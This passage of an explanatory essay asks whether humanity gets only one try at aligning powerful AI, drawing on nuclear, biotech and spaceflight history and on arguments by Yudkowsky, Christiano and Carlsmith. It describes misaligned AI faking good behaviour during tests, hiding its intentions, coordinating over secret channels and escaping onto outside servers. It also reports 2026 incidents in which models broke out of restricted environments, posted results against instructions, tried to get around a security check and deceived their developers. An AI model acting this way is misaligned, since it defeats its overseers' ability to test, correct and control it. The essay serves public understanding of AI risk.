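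Governments are now doing less to lower the risk by agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises President Trump for turning down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to its main limits in the meantime. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no time frame for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as seeing no grounds to say that formal talks would follow. More hopefully, Xi did not repeat China's usual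 demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice come closer to what Hawking wanted. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments.

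About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and some experiments were to be postponed. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when tests and experience suggested that most of the work was much safer than people had feared.

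The foresight for which Asilomar is often praised consisted mostly of making trial and error safe. The scientists did not know whether recombinant bacteria were dangerous, so they arranged to find out in places where a mistake would probably stay small, which is close to what Morone and Woodhouse recommend. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. But the pause lasted less than a year, and a delay that short was reasonable when nobody could yet rule out an epidemic.

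The meeting also left out biological weapons, and laboratory safety rules could not stop a government from developing them deliberately. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

Contained trials are much less attractive for mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, among them Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, warned in the journal *Science* that such a cell should not be created without strong evidence that it would be safe.

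They reasoned that immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off normal defences. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in it, and it could still feed on nutrients that have no left or right form. If it escaped and spread, there might be no way to remove it from the environment. Several of the scientists, including Adamala, had hoped to make mirror cells, and she gave up that work.

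They thought building a mirror cell was at least a decade away, and they used the time to start a wider discussion. Scientists discussed the question at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. Deciding where to stop the research is harder. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without a living cell. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make production easier but would also bring scientists closer to building a mirror cell. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included mirror life among its reasons for setting the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, and complained that the international community still had no plan for it.

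No binding ban on mirror cells exists, but restraint has been fairly easy so far. Few laboratories have the skills to pursue one, and their leading scientists described the hazard before anyone had built a product or a career on mirror cells. The first laboratory to make one would gain little beyond prestige. Restraint is harder in synthetic biology as a whole. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Far more people can do that kind of work, and developing vaccines is a good reason to do it.

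### How far the comparison carries to AI

Strong AI shares some of the conditions that helped the biologists, since a few companies lead the field and people have discussed the danger for decades. But the rewards for building it first are enormous, as they seemed to be to governments building the bomb, and even people with good intentions may rush. The handling of mirror bacteria is therefore better evidence that people can plan ahead than that they will do so for AI.

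The ignition problem offers a different model, in which scientists calculate the danger before a decisive test. In 2025 Tegmark and three students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI, modelled on Compton's estimate before Trinity. The physicists at Los Alamos could use known laws about how hot gas loses energy, and their answer was reassuring even when they made every doubtful assumption pessimistic. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a highly capable AI will do, so any such probability would depend heavily on judgement, and the chance that the argument behind it is flawed could easily be larger than the probability itself.

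## Whether AI allows only one chance

Hawking did not explain why people might be unable to correct a mistake with strong AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, offers an explanation in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He writes that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned.

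### Why tests on weaker AI could mislead

Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they could retry after every failure. He also writes that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand. His standard for success is low, and he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

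He thinks the difficulty comes from how developers train AI. They let it act, grade what it does and adjust it. They cannot grade actions that would kill them, so they have to train and test the AI while it is too weak to defeat them. An aligned AI would behave well both in those tests and after it became strong enough to defeat them, but a misaligned AI that understood its position would also behave well in the tests, because developers would otherwise retrain it or shut it off.

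Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems. He guesses, without data, that deliberate deception would appear about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, so about half of them would appear after it. Researchers could provoke some of the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee which ones to provoke, and their solutions would have to keep working in far more capable AI.

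In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the argument to a wider public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as the pretend dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. The townspeople can still throw Bob out, so his good conduct there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

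### Space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which uses three historical examples. The first is Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers lost the radio link they needed to correct the mistake and never regained contact.

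In his second example, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers' tests differ much more from real conditions, and that developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe.

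The third is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop another German invasion. French planners expected the forested Ardennes to delay an attacker for at least three days, and more probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. French soldiers fought many battles and could lose one without losing the war, but France could not start the war again with better defences.

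Yudkowsky uses this example against people who find comfort in gradual progress. The German army also arrived gradually, one battalion after another, and France still had no time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences. Gradual progress helps only if people can learn and respond faster than the danger grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, similarly warns that if AI speeds up technological change, people by default will not have time for "slow trial and error".

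These examples show how a first attempt can fail, but not how often. Viking 1 was also America's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked there for more than six years on a mission planned to last ninety days. Germany's first attempt to attack through the Ardennes succeeded. To conclude that disaster is probable, Yudkowsky needs both the claim that there is only one try and his further claim that developers understand AI too poorly to succeed.

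### How much carries over

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepts that there will be a critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating that claim with a much stronger one, that people can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures beforehand. He expects researchers to learn a lot, for example by building small models of alignment failures and by studying how an AI might fake good behaviour before any AI does it well enough to be dangerous.

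Christiano also doubts that AI will go from safe to dangerous in a single leap. Developers can keep training it as its abilities gradually increase, so each step may be fairly small. He thinks an AI would struggle to hide great abilities for long, because training rewards impressive work and selects against systems that hold back. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

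Christiano is worried about the outcome. In most industries, a product that fails badly does not sell, so its maker has to fix it. He thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not so much harder for science.

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 list that weaker systems can provide information, and in 2026 he called the stronger claim a misrepresentation. The remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn from weaker systems. If twenty separate flaws could each turn a superintelligence against people, and work on weaker systems has a 95% chance of finding and permanently fixing each one, the chance of fixing all twenty is about 36%. If the chance for each flaw is 99%, the chance of fixing them all is 82%. This arithmetic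 treats the flaws as independent and every one as fatal, which favours Yudkowsky. But it shows why the disagreement can't be settled just by saying that people will learn a lot, and nobody has measured how likely they are to fix each flaw.

Whether people get survivable warnings about AI depends partly on what a misaligned AI would do while it was still weak. It might try to seize power with only a 10% chance of success if it expected developers to replace it soon with a stronger AI that had different goals. A failed attempt would be a very useful warning. But if AI systems learned to hide their intentions before they could take over, researchers would catch only the clumsy ones. A fix that worked on those might just teach later systems to hide better.

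The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that even a sip from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water might contain a deadly poison. Hardly anyone worries about it, because poison is so unlikely. A terminal failure is frightening only when it is also reasonably probable. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous.

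The Apollo programme shows how much practice it can take to get something right the first time. Robotic probes landed on the Moon before any astronaut did. After three astronauts died in a fire on the ground in 1967, engineers redesigned the spacecraft. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed almost everything except the final descent, coming within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Rehearsals may be less reliable for AI, because an AI may be able to tell a rehearsal from the real thing and behave differently, whereas the Moon's gravity was the same for both.

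### One AI, a group or a crowd

People usually imagine the critical try as the moment when a single AI becomes able to take over. Carlsmith points out that this moment might never come, and that AI could also defeat humanity in other ways.

For a single AI to take over, it would need to be stronger than everyone and everything that might oppose it. For example, a company's AI might automate AI research and improve itself so quickly that within weeks no government or rival system could resist it. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by spreading power widely and strengthening defences, so that no single system could take over.

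But those defences may themselves consist of AI. A bank might need one AI to stop another from hacking it, a laboratory might need one to check the work of another, and an army might need its own to face an enemy's. Although no single system could take over, all of them together could if they coordinated. Developers could make coordination harder by closing off channels the systems might use to communicate secretly. Carlsmith expects this to become difficult once the systems are far more intelligent than the people watching them.

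AI systems could also defeat humanity without agreeing to act together. Suppose one escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have time to regain control and fix the weakness if the escapes are six months apart, but may not if they are only days apart. A war could trigger many such attempts at once by improving many systems' chances of success, and one system's attempt could prompt others to join in.

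"Only one chance" fits some of these futures better than others. In the slow, uncoordinated case, people would get many chances and could still waste them all. In the other cases, people might not know they were making a critical attempt, and surviving it would not end the danger, because someone could build a stronger AI the next year.

All these cases involve AI acting against people's wishes. The physicist Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this emphasis is a mistake. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence will confer, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. If he is right, people could pass Yudkowsky's test by building an AI that does exactly what its users ask, and still make a terminal error with it.

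### Releasing AI in order to learn

Many AI researchers expect AI to become safe as other machines did, through gradual improvement. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared urgent calls to work out how to control superhuman AI to someone in 1925 demanding safety rules for passenger jets. Nobody could have made jets safe before inventing them, and engineers then made them safe over decades of careful work. LeCun is right that it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows its design. But a jet crash never threatened to kill the people who would investigate it, so the comparison assumes that people would also survive an AI failure and be able to learn from it, which is the point in dispute.

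OpenAI defends iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successively stronger systems and learning from each. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by March 2025, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may have to confine riskier systems to controlled settings or trusted users.

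OpenAI cites GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019, as an example of its older, more cautious thinking. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, disputed this. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the launch was already iterative deployment (Fortune, 2025). His account suggests that a company can learn from a model's use and still hold it back until people understand it better.

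MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects to the policy itself. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI's argument does not really answer this, because continuous progress can still lead to a system whose failure nobody survives. But MIRI's advice requires every developer capable of building superintelligence to wait.

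Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) accepts that early work on aligning human-level AI will probably depend on trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train a model and then examine it with several largely independent methods, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release.

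Anthropic admits that each time developers reject a model that fails the tests and try again, they select slightly for models that can fool the tests. It thinks developers might safely repeat this loop thousands of times if they have many good and varied tests, but with only two or three, even a handful of repeats could end badly.

How much a pass is worth also depends on how often training succeeds. Let *a* be the share of training attempts that produce an aligned model, and *m* the chance that a misaligned one slips past every test. If aligned models always pass, the probability that a passing model is aligned is

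*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

Suppose the tests miss 1% of misaligned models. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, developers need about two attempts on average to get a pass, and a model that passes is 99% likely to be aligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, they need about fifty, and a model that passes is only about 50% likely to be aligned. Developers should therefore trust a success less when it follows a long run of failures, unless they have learned enough during those attempts to raise *a*.

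The proposal covers only AI at roughly the level of human experts. Anthropic expects the proposal's main assumptions to start failing with systems that reason much better than people, and hopes that early systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. This narrows Anthropic's disagreement with Yudkowsky about superintelligence. Relying on AI for safety research also moves the decisive moment earlier, because misaligned systems could sabotage the work meant to make their successors safe.

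### The evidence from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which learning from use worked. According to the company, staff had been trying out an unreleased model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once got out of its restricted environment and posted results publicly, although its users had told it to share them only inside the company.

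OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

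This is good evidence for releasing models to a few people first and watching them closely. But the failures were fairly easy to recognise. In another incident, the model told its user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around a security check. Yudkowsky is worried about an AI that would hide such an attempt. Even the harmless public post was hard to take back, because other researchers had already used its contents before OpenAI withdrew it.

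Weeks later, in August, another unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

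Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly say that OpenAI found the problem and stopped the release. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the shelved model suggests that alignment does not reliably carry over from one system to the next, even when the two are closely related and the developer is checking for problems.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that in July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In October METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, developers have been safe so far largely because their models have not been capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so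 the critical try is still to come. This safety disappears as models improve, even if people have used many earlier ones without disaster.

Some employees at the companies also seem to have lost confidence. Axios reported in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees doubted whether their strongest internal models could ever be safe to release. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios was reporting opinions and gave no count of the employees who held them, but such employees know about models that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, which is a problem for any policy that assumes the danger begins at release.

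The industry also appears to want help slowing down. Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that about 1,337 employees had asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. OpenAI says it will support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, and quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution". A company that relied entirely on correcting mistakes afterwards would have little reason to support such measures.

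### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In May OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

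Both state laws require developers to plan for disasters, and incident reports can help officials learn from failures that people survive. California also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which matters if the attempt that must succeed could come before any release.

Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model, and neither sets a level of risk at which they must stop. The companies largely choose those limits themselves.
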